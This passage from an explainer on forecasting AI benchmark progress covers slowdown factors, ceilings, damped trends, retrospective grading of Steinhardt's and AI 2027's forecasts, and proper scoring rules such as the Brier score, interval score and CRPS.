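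| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Factor that would have been right | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.31 |

On MATH, a straight-line forecast would have been 15.5 points too high, and the slowdown factor reduced that error to 1.6 points. Using the more exact rate of 2.7 points a month, the factor that would have matched the actual score is 0.59, almost the same as the one used in the forecast.

On both benchmarks, the trend with his slowdown factor was closer to the result than his final median was. The median was 3.4 points too high on MATH and 4.4 points too low on MMLU. Moving towards the Metaculus crowd made the MATH forecast slightly worse. Two differences this small could easily be luck, so they are not a good reason to leave out other evidence next time.

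For MMLU, the same result can look like a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on the starting score. Progress ran at 85% of its old pace if measured from 74.2%, and at 131% if measured from the official record. The date of the starting score matters too. Chinchilla's record was already three months old at the end of June 2022, and nobody had beaten it. Over the full 15 months from Chinchilla's release, the trend predicts a gain of 18 points. The actual gain was 18.9 points, so the factor is 1.05 and progress did not slow.

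Starting from 74.2% was reasonable, because a record reflects only what has already been built and tested, and Steinhardt had good evidence that a better score was within reach. Google's Flan-PaLM passed that mark within months, scoring 75.2%. But he measured the past rate of progress from official records, which presumably also rose partly because developers combined existing methods. Adding 6.7 points for one such combination and then a year of trend growth therefore risks counting the same kind of progress twice. If this was double counting, it did not make the forecast too high, because the model that set the new record scored better than either calculation implied.

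A slowdown factor therefore means little without its starting score, starting date and past rate. A forecaster who learned from this case that MMLU scores rise at 0.85 of their past rate, and then applied 0.85 to an official record, would be mixing two incompatible methods. The resulting forecast for June 2023 would be 79.7%, nearly 7 points too low.

The factor for MATH also depends on which results count. The 69.6% comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), in which OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 to write out solutions one step at a time and sampled up to 1,860 solutions to each problem. Choosing among them by majority vote gave 69.6%, while picking the solution that a verifier rated highest gave 78.2%. The verifier was a second model, trained on human judgements of individual steps, that estimated the chance that every step in a solution was correct.

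The higher score, 78.2%, did not count because the forecasting question's rules barred training on the test set. Lightman and colleagues had trained the verifier partly on solutions to 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. They measured the score only on the other 500, which they had kept out of training, so it is still decent evidence of what the system could do, even though the wording of the rule excludes it. If the score had counted, the right slowdown factor would have been 0.80 instead of 0.55.

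Steinhardt also settled unclear cases for this question, and he admitted that being both forecaster and judge was a little awkward. His ruling made little difference to how good his forecast looked, because a score of 78.2% would also have been well within the range he expected, at about his 64th percentile.

Even without the dispute over the verifier, the factor would be uncertain because the test was small. With 500 problems, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, which translates to about 0.06 in the factor. That is too imprecise to distinguish a true factor of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

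### Did the expected improvements happen?

A forecast can be close to the result for the wrong reasons, so Steinhardt also checked his list of improvements against what had raised the MATH score. The table gives his estimates in percentage points.

| Source of improvement | Forecast in July 2022 | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers better than by majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | about 10, but disqualified |
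| More fine-tuning on mathematical text | about 5 | −1, because there was less |
| Better chain-of-thought reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, but probably would not happen | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, but might not happen | 5 |
| More training data overall | not on the list | 2 |

He had foreseen most of the sources of improvement, but had forgotten that developers usually also train larger models on more data, which brings a further gain. He had also assumed that every change would be an improvement. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned the new record-holder on only about 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical text, against 26 billion for Minerva, so this change probably made the model worse.

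Steinhardt believes the gain from chain-of-thought reasoning came from distillation, in which developers train a model further on its own successful solutions. He had been thinking of better prompts for a finished model. Lightman and colleagues used distillation only to get solutions with one step on each line, and wrote that they did not intend it to teach new skills. But Steinhardt pointed to earlier work in which a similar technique had raised another model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 74% to 82%.

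These estimates are much less certain than the score itself. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, and nobody had tested the model with each ingredient removed in turn. The 8 points for distillation are essentially what remained after Steinhardt accounted for everything else. The 4 points for balancing size and data are his own 2022 estimate reused, so their match with the forecast doesn't show that the forecast was right. His check is better evidence of which improvements happened than of how much each contributed.

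On MMLU he had expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, and it did. GPT-4 set the record after seeing five example questions in its prompt, with no special training for the test. It didn't use the improved chain-of-thought prompting he had expected, or a system for looking up facts, which he had given a 20% chance. His starting score of 74.2% assumed a model that combined the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva, and it is hard to say whether GPT-4 did. He guessed that mathematics made up a larger share of its training data than of Chinchilla's, but OpenAI had not released the details.

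Steinhardt thought his reasoning was "good but not great" on MATH and fairly good on MMLU, but warned that two forecasts are very few to judge by. Both results fell in the middle half of his distributions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would achieve this only 25% of the time, and one whose distributions were half as wide as they should be would achieve it about 7% of the time (assuming bell-shaped distributions). Two such results therefore favour the calibrated forecaster by less than four to one.

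Even that overstates the evidence, because the two results were not independent. GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and Lightman and colleagues built their MATH system on GPT-4. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 after the end of June 2023, both records would probably have been lower. The success of both forecasts therefore depended partly on the same correct guess, that a much better language model would arrive in time.

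### Choosing the factor by judgement

The adjustment is ad hoc because no rule fixed beforehand determines the slowdown factor from the evidence. Steinhardt chose 0.6 for one benchmark and 0.75 for the other after looking at the same kind of history for both. Another forecaster could have chosen 0.4 or 0.8 for MATH, which would have given a forecast of 64% or 78%. All of these choices are defensible, and the 14-point gap between those two forecasts is larger than the error in his final forecast.

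Forecasters can rely less on intuition by measuring the slowdown factor from an earlier forecast. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) does this for *AI 2027*, the group's detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. The group compared its numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Steinhardt's factors, by contrast, were fractions of the past pace. The group then stretched the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. Events that the scenario placed in 2027, about 21 to 33 months after its publication, would instead come after about 32 to 51 months, between late 2027 and mid-2029.

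A measured slowdown factor still depends on how the results are averaged. AI Futures Project averaged its results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and the group did not want those to dominate. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75%.

The starting score can matter as much here as it did for MMLU. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, so the gain from 72% was only 19% of the predicted gain. But the 72% appears to be o3's five-attempt score. Measured from the single-attempt record of about 62%, the actual gain was 54% of the gain needed to reach 85%.

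A slowdown factor measured over one year may not hold for the next. By October 2026, Todd (2026) put progress at 70 to 90% of the *AI 2027* pace in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The following month, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) abandoned their slower outlook after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of AI speeding up progress as much as they now thought it had was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

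Todd says that discounting the recent trend made his own forecasts too low. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older trend, so he often forecast something halfway between the two. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the midpoint between the old rate of 6 points a year and the new rate of 14 is 10, which is equivalent to applying a slowdown factor of 0.71 to the new rate. The faster trend continued. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, but the record had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but the best system had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

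Todd also blames a mistake that affects any slowdown factor applied to percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Todd had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who adds points at a steady rate to a score near the floor will forecast too low, even if she expects no slowdown. She can avoid this by applying the factor to the yearly rise in log-odds. Steinhardt had less need to do this because both of his starting scores were above 50%.

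A slowdown factor is still a judgement when it is written down in advance, but writing it down prevents the forecaster from choosing the calculation after seeing the result. With hindsight, anyone could pick the MMLU starting score that made their preferred factor look right. Steinhardt published his starting scores, rates and factors separately, so a reader can work out which of them was off and by how much. His list of improvements also let him discover that he had forgotten about training data, which he could not have learned from the final percentages alone.

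A written forecast can also show quickly that an adjustment was too small. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra describes a forecast she made in January 2026 for METR's time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to less than 20 hours. She suspected progress had recently sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them. But the estimate was already half her median for December, and she concluded that her upward adjustment was too cautious.

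## When is it right to expect a slowdown?

Forecasters usually give one of four reasons for expecting a trend to slow: the benchmark has a ceiling, developers make the easy gains first, spending on computing power and staff cannot keep growing at the same rate, or recent progress was unusually fast and will probably return to a more ordinary pace. Each can be a good reason, but they call for different corrections. For example, a ceiling slows gains on one benchmark, while a shortage of computing power would slow progress on nearly all of them.

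### The ceiling

A score cannot pass its ceiling, so progress on every benchmark eventually slows. On a sigmoid, the rate of progress is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the score as a share of the ceiling. The table gives this rate as a percentage of its maximum, which occurs when p = 0.5.

| Score as a share of the ceiling | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
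| Rate of progress | 36% | 64% | 100% | 84% | 64% | 36% | 19% |

The ceiling therefore matters little until the score is quite close to it. At low scores, the same formula implies a speed-up, with the record gaining points almost three times as fast at 50% as at 10%. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the early scores and then multiplies it by 0.6 is adjusting in the wrong direction.

A benchmark's age gives a rough idea of how close scores are to its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) rated 60 benchmarks for saturation and found that older ones were more saturated on average, while those with larger test sets were less so. But age adds little if the forecaster already knows the current score and has a decent estimate of the ceiling.

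### Easy gains first

Steinhardt's factor of 60% for MATH relied on a pattern of large early gains followed by smaller ones. He saw it mainly in a chart by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, a paper that proposes tests to which people keep adding questions that defeat the latest models. The chart shows progress over time on several popular benchmarks, all on one scale:

normalised score = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

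On this scale, the first system to take a test is at −1 and human performance is at 0. Steinhardt also looked at a benchmark on which the record rose from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four months to pass 90%. In log-odds, the record rose by 1.1 in the first two months and by 0.4 in the next four, so progress slowed more than fivefold. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% cannot explain this slowdown, because its log-odds rise at a constant rate.

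The pattern may arise because the first scores on a new benchmark usually come from its creators, who try a few existing models without much tuning. Other teams then apply better methods they already have. This gain happens only once, so a slope measured over a benchmark's first few months will often be too steep to extrapolate.

The chart is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it covers popular benchmarks, which may not be typical. Kiela and colleagues also used it to make almost the opposite point, that models once took decades to match people on a benchmark but by 2021 routinely did so within a few years. GLUE, a set of language tasks that its creators considered beyond the methods of the day, saturated within a year. Progress may slow within each benchmark while becoming faster from one benchmark to the next. The speedup across benchmarks matters more for forecasting a capability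 index, which combines many of them.

Not all benchmarks start with a burst. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes three common patterns, which are steady growth, levelling off, and a long stagnation followed by a burst. MATH followed the third pattern until June 2022. If MMLU is put on the Dynabench scale, with GPT-3's 43.9% at −1 and the expert estimate of 89.8% at 0, Chinchilla reached −0.49 after about 20 months and GPT-4 reached −0.07 about 12 months later. Progress therefore sped up from 0.026 to 0.034 a month, with no sign that the easy gains had run out.

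Developers' efforts can also keep a popular benchmark's scores rising. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that heavily cited benchmarks are more saturated, but they also tend to be older. The correlation between citations and saturation was only 0.22 after controlling for age and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though a sample of 60 is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Laboratories' training priorities are probably a better guide to a slowdown than citations. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures and notes that they mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated their efforts and a computer can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no external tools. A forecaster therefore has more reason to expect a slowdown on a test that is unlike anything in current training.

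Some gains are easy because of the scale used to measure them. Fithian (2026) re-estimated METR's time horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted while models were crossing the easier range would be too steep, so forecasters would be right to expect slower progress afterwards.

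Even so, the time horizons of leading models kept growing quickly after leaving that range. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. A forecaster who correctly discounted for the easy range would still have needed to allow for faster progress in the models.

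### Inputs that cannot keep growing

Suppose a model's ability rises by the same amount each time its training compute grows tenfold. If compute used to grow by a factor of g₁ each year and will now grow by a factor of g₂, the slowdown factor is

f = ln(g₂) / ln(g₁)

If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, f is 0.5. But better training methods let developers get more from the same compute. If these methods make compute three times as effective every year, growth in effective compute slows from twelvefold to sixfold, and f is 0.72. A forecaster who ignores these improvements will therefore discount the trend too much.

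This factor applies to the yearly rise in a capability index or in log-odds. To use it, a forecaster also needs specific evidence of when growth will slow, such as companies' spending plans or the time it takes to build power stations. Spending on AI cannot grow several-fold a year forever, but that alone is no reason to expect it to slow within the next twelve months.

People make a similar argument about inference, the computation a model does while answering. If scores are rising mainly because developers spend more on each task, progress will slow when the cost becomes too high. *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes that this explains recent gains. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than their time horizon. If cost grows more slowly, models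 are getting cheaper per hour of human work, and cost is not a good reason to expect a slowdown soon.

### After an unusual jump

A very tall parent's children are usually tall, but less so than the parent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it applies to rates of progress too. If m is the long-run rate, a forecaster can estimate the next period's rate as

next rate = m + r × (recent rate − m)

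where r is the correlation between the rates in successive periods. With r = 1 the recent pace continues, and with r = 0 it returns to the long-run average. Todd's habit of forecasting halfway between the old and new trends amounts to r = 0.5.

A low r makes sense if the fast period had a cause that will not recur, or if the forecaster chose the period because something surprising had happened in it. Steinhardt's figure of 2.9 points a month on MATH is an example, since nearly all of the gain came from one model. The scores give no reason to expect the record itself to fall, since whoever made the jump still has the model.

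New methods are the main reason to choose a higher r. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training, but capability scores of 127 and 149. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds. At 6 points a year, the rate for models without reasoning on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years.

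Progress didn't return to normal after that jump, although the jump looked like a temporary one. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid that put the inflection point of METR's time horizons in the past. They also built a model in which base and reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, and it predicted an inflection point in the near future. Nine months later, time horizons were still growing exponentially.

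A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running collection of short posts, compares two such jumps. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same one-off increase from reasoning training at different times.

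If so, the faster rate could continue without doubling again, and the right slowdown factor for the new trend would be about 1. Lifland and colleagues had interpreted Anthropic's speed-up as a sign that AI was accelerating its own development, which would justify a factor above 1. Neither explanation supports expecting a return to the old rate.

### Damped trends

Statisticians have a standard formula for a trend that fades. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed

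forecast = level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × trend

where the level is the current value, the trend is the recent gain per month, h is the number of months ahead and φ is a number between 0 and 1. Each month's gain is φ times the previous month's. With φ = 1 the forecast is a straight line.

Suppose the record score on a benchmark is 40% and has been rising by 2 points a month. The table compares a damped trend with a constant slowdown factor that gives nearly the same one-year forecast.

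| Months ahead | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 46% | 52% | 64% | 88% | 112% |
| Constant factor of 0.5 | 43% | 46% | 52% | 64% | 76% |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 | 44.9% | 48.4% | 52.9% | 56.6% | 57.6% |
| Constant factor that would match the damped trend | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

With a constant factor, progress slows immediately and then stays at the lower rate. With damping, it starts close to its old rate and almost stops by the third year. The damped forecast never passes 58%, no matter how far ahead it looks. A factor chosen for one year therefore can't be used unchanged for another period. Steinhardt's 60% over 12 months corresponds to a φ of about 0.92, which would give only 41% over 24 months.

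Damping the trend is a good default for ordinary business data. Damped trends have done well in forecasting competitions, where researchers compare methods on thousands of series with known outcomes. The M4 competition used 100,000 series, mostly from business, economics and finance. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports an average error of about 12.7% for exponential smoothing with a damped trend, 13.8% with a full linear trend and 13.1% with no trend. The winning entry, which combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, had an error of about 11.4%.

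It's less clear that benchmark scores behave the same way. *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (McKenzie and Gardner, 2010) showed that damping makes sense if a trend lasts for a while and is then replaced by a new one that could go up or down. In that case, φ is the chance that the trend continues for another month. A φ of 0.9 implies a 28% chance that it lasts a year.

Epoch AI's four years of index data contain one clear change of trend. One change in 48 months suggests a φ of about 0.98, or a slowdown factor of 0.87 over a year. This discount is much milder than Steinhardt's, but it may still be too strong. The formula assumes that a new trend will average zero, but progress on the index sped up when its trend changed.

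### Do adjustments by judgement help?

The best evidence on this comes from companies that forecast sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. A computer made each initial forecast, and staff could then change it. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies.

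Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Planners probably made large changes only when they had a definite reason, such as a coming promotion, but may have made small ones without much reason. Downward adjustments also helped much more often than upward ones, because the planners tended to be too optimistic about sales. That finding may not apply to AI, where forecasters have often been too cautious. The finding about small adjustments seems more likely to apply.

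People also reduce trends without any special information. Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, asked people to continue series of numbers, and the forecasts were too low for rising series and too high for falling ones. But when a series had a shallow slope or was already levelling off, people made the trend too steep. Starting from the last value and not moving far enough from it could explain the first error but not the second.

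The results fit better with the idea that people have learned how trends usually behave. Many natural trends fade, so it is sensible to expect a trend to fade when you know nothing else about it, but this habit leads to errors when the trend doesn't fade. A forecaster who feels sure that progress on a benchmark must slow should therefore check whether she has a reason specific to AI or would feel the same about any rising line.

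### Counting the ceiling twice

A sigmoid already slows near its ceiling, so a forecaster who lowers its predicted gains because of the ceiling makes the same correction twice. For example, a sigmoid that rises from 40% to 64%, 83% and 93% over three years gains 24 points in the first year and 10 in the last. Multiplying the last gain by 0.6 reduces it to 6 points. That would be right only if something besides the ceiling were also slowing progress, and even then it would be better to reduce the rate at which the log-odds rise.

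Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made a small adjustment of this kind in January 2026. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for the end of 2026. That corresponds to about 85% on the three main tiers of FrontierMath, but she forecast "maybe 80%" because progress would probably slow as the benchmark neared saturation. For benchmarks far from saturation, she did not lower the score implied by the index.

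The 85% forecast already allowed for a slowdown near 100%, because a sigmoid converts the index to a score. If an index of 154 corresponds to the end-of-2025 record of 40.7%, the forecast rise of 15 index points adds 2.1 to the log-odds and about 44 percentage points to the score. Another 15 index points would add only about 13 percentage points. Cutting the forecast from 85% to 80% allows for an additional slowdown, equal to 0.35 in log-odds or about two months of progress on the index.

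Her adjustment would be reasonable if she thought the ceiling was below 100%. With a ceiling of about 92% and the same rise in log-odds, the forecast comes to almost exactly 80%. But she gave the general slowdown near saturation as her reason, and the sigmoid already includes that.

The errors in FrontierMath affected the forecast far more than the 5-point adjustment did. Epoch AI's estimate of faulty questions implies a ceiling of about 57% on the original version, which would rule out both 80% and 85%. The same calculation with that ceiling gives about 54%. On a corrected version with a ceiling near 100%, 85% would again be the natural forecast. A forecaster therefore needs to know which version will count before deciding how much progress will slow.

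### A guessed factor and a measured one

The 65% that AI Futures Project measured for *AI 2027* is a share of the predicted pace, whereas Steinhardt's guessed 60% was a share of the past pace, so the first can't replace the second. Suppose a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a scenario predicts a gain of 16 for the next year. If the actual gain is 10.4 points, progress has run at 65% of the predicted pace but slightly faster than before. That measurement would be no reason to multiply the old trend by 0.65 and forecast a slowdown.

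The measured factor is also an average of very different results. AI Futures Project's main ways of averaging the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, grew at 104% of the pace in AI Futures Project's corrected model but 66% of the pace on an erroneous graph it had published.

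One of the largest shortfalls was in how much AI speeds up software research. In a reply on the AI Futures blog, one of the forecasters explained that the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Its new estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the start of the year, so measuring from the old estimate showed almost no progress, although the group believed there had been a good deal. He thought this arguably made the grade too harsh.

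AI Futures Project then added a separate slowdown because it expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly. This delayed the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence, which had been set between late 2027 and mid-2029, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. To avoid double counting, the group first fitted its model to the earlier dates without this slowdown and then switched the slowdown on. Compute growth had been mostly on pace in 2025, so the 65% did not already include much of the effect.

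### A slowdown that did not come

At the start of 2026, someone with access to OpenAI's internal data could have made a good case that progress in pretraining would remain slow. Researchers calculate pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

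The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely improved for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for 13 models, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own software (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to these figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

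The typical chance the model gave to the correct next token had been growing by about 2% a year and was now growing by about 17%. A slowdown factor of 0.6 would have predicted that loss would fall by 0.013 a year, but even the old trend with no discount would have predicted a fall of only 0.022. Nearly all of the error would therefore have come from missing the change in trend.

The exact size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. Mowshowitz doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, but OpenAI acknowledges that the test data set is small. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate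 the effects of larger training runs and better methods.

There is also a good argument that the fast period won't last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale pretraining for about two years. It may then have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that was already available. Since GPT-3.5, the loss has fallen by an average of roughly 0.045 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the recent one. If gw is right, this average is probably a better starting point for next year's forecast than the recent rate.

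Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, includes the company's loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept improving while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

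Even if the loss keeps falling faster, benchmark scores may not speed up with it. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have improved in the two respects at different times. Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capabilities while hardly changing the loss. For now, a forecaster of benchmark scores has no good reason to multiply the trend by seven, though she has reason to leave more room above her median for a speed-up than a slowdown factor alone would suggest.

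## How is a forecast scored once the result is known?

The simplest way to score a forecast is to measure how far its median was from the result, but this ignores the rest of the distribution. The two invented forecasters both had a median of 71%, but her 90% interval ran from 53% to 89% and his ran from 51% to 96%. If the record turns out to be 94%, they get the same score, although only his interval contains the result.

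A scoring rule avoids this problem by turning the whole forecast and the result into a single number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that some statisticians write scores as rewards, where higher is better, and others as penalties, where lower is better. Readers therefore need to check which convention a score uses.

### Making honesty pay

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. It is strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, set out the general theory. Let S(P, Q) be the expected penalty for reporting the distribution P when the result really comes from Q. The rule is proper if

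S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability she gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will land on six. Reporting the true chance of about 17% scores 0.72 on average, but reporting 5% scores 0.80. Reporting 0% would score 0.83, so the best strategy is to claim that a six is impossible.

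The Brier score fixes this for yes/no questions by squaring the error:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the reported probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose the forecaster privately believes the chance is q. Her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term on the right, because it depends only on her belief. The second term is zero when she reports p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting her true belief gives her the lowest expected penalty.

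Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that some system will pass 80% on a benchmark this year. The table compares her expected Brier score with her expected penalty under a rule that uses the absolute difference between p and y.

| Reported probability | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier score | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Expected plain distance | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

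Under the plain distance, she should claim to be certain. Squaring makes large errors cost disproportionately more, which is enough to remove the temptation.

An improper rule can mislead researchers even when nobody is trying to game it. Gneiting and Raftery studied 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed too closely, so the forecasts were too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by a range of factors to find which gave the best average score. Under four proper rules, the best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41, which correctly widened the forecasts. Under two improper rules, it was 0.05 and 0.02, which would have removed nearly all the uncertainty.

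One of those improper rules scored a forecast by the probability it gave to values within one millibar of the result. It would be easy to grade benchmark forecasts the same way, by the probability they gave to scores within a point or two of the outcome. Forecasters would then do best by putting all their probability around the most likely score.

### Scoring percentiles and intervals

Many forecasters give a few percentiles instead of a full distribution. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, grades one percentile at a time. If the forecaster gives r as the percentile at level τ (0.95 for the 95th) and the result is s, her penalty is

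- τ × (s − r) if the result is above r
- (1 − τ) × (r − s) if the result is below r

For the 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each point by which the result exceeds the forecaster's figure and 0.05 for each point by which it falls short. Raising her figure by one point lowers the penalty by 0.95 if the result is higher and raises it by 0.05 if the result is lower. The expected changes cancel when she thinks a lower result is 19 times as likely as a higher one, which means she gives a lower result a 95% chance.

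In the opening example, she gave 89% as her 95th percentile and he gave 96%. If the result is 94%, her penalty is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 and his is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. If the result is 71%, her penalty is 0.9 and his is 1.25, slightly larger because his 95th percentile was further above the result.

For the median, τ is 0.5 and the loss is half the distance between the median and the result. That distance is therefore a good way to score the median, but it doesn't score anything else in the forecast.

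The interval score combines the two ends of an interval:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the result misses

Here α is the probability left outside the interval, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1, and each point by which the result misses the interval adds 20 to the score. A result inside the interval gets no second penalty. Lower scores are better.

| 90% interval | Score if the result is 75 | Score if the result is 85 |
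|---|---|---|
| 60 to 80 | 20 | 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 |
| 50 to 90 | 40 | 40 |

The narrow interval's score is better by 20 when the interval contains the result and worse by 80 when the result is 85. If these were the only two possible outcomes, the narrow interval would be the better choice as long as the chance of 85 was below 20%.

Because of the factor of 20, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score, but it also subtracts 20 if the result is higher still. Since lower scores are better, the extra point is worth adding until there is only a 5% chance that the result lands above the interval. The same argument applies at the lower end. For the two forecasters in the opening example, a result of 94% gives her a score of 36 + 20 × 5 = 136 and him a score of 45.

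Choosing the narrowest intervals among those that contain the result about as often as they should can favor a worse forecast. Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval on 100,000 simulated forecasts, and all three contained the result about 95% of the time. The kind with the smallest average width, 3.79, had an interval score of 10.64, while the standard kind had an average width of 4.00 and a better (lower) score of 9.55. The narrowest kind achieved its low average by shrinking to a single point when uncertainty was greatest, which is when a user most needs a range.

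### Scoring the whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numeric questions. F(x) is again the probability that the forecaster gives to a result of x or less. For every possible x, her forecast contains an answer to the yes/no question "Will the result be x or less?" The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all these questions:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ s})² dx

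The term 1{x ≥ s} is 1 if x is at least as high as the result s, and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. The CRPS has the same units as the benchmark, so for a benchmark scored in percent, a CRPS of 4 means 4 percentage points. If someone forecasts only a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result, so it can be used to compare a point forecast with a full distribution. The CRPS equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all percentiles.

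Gneiting and Raftery give a second formula, which is easier to use when the forecast is a set of simulated results, such as the output of a bootstrap:

CRPS = E|X − s| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the actual result, and the second subtracts half the average distance between two draws. Without the second term, a forecaster would do best by putting all the probability on the median.

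The logarithmic score uses only the probability near the actual result:

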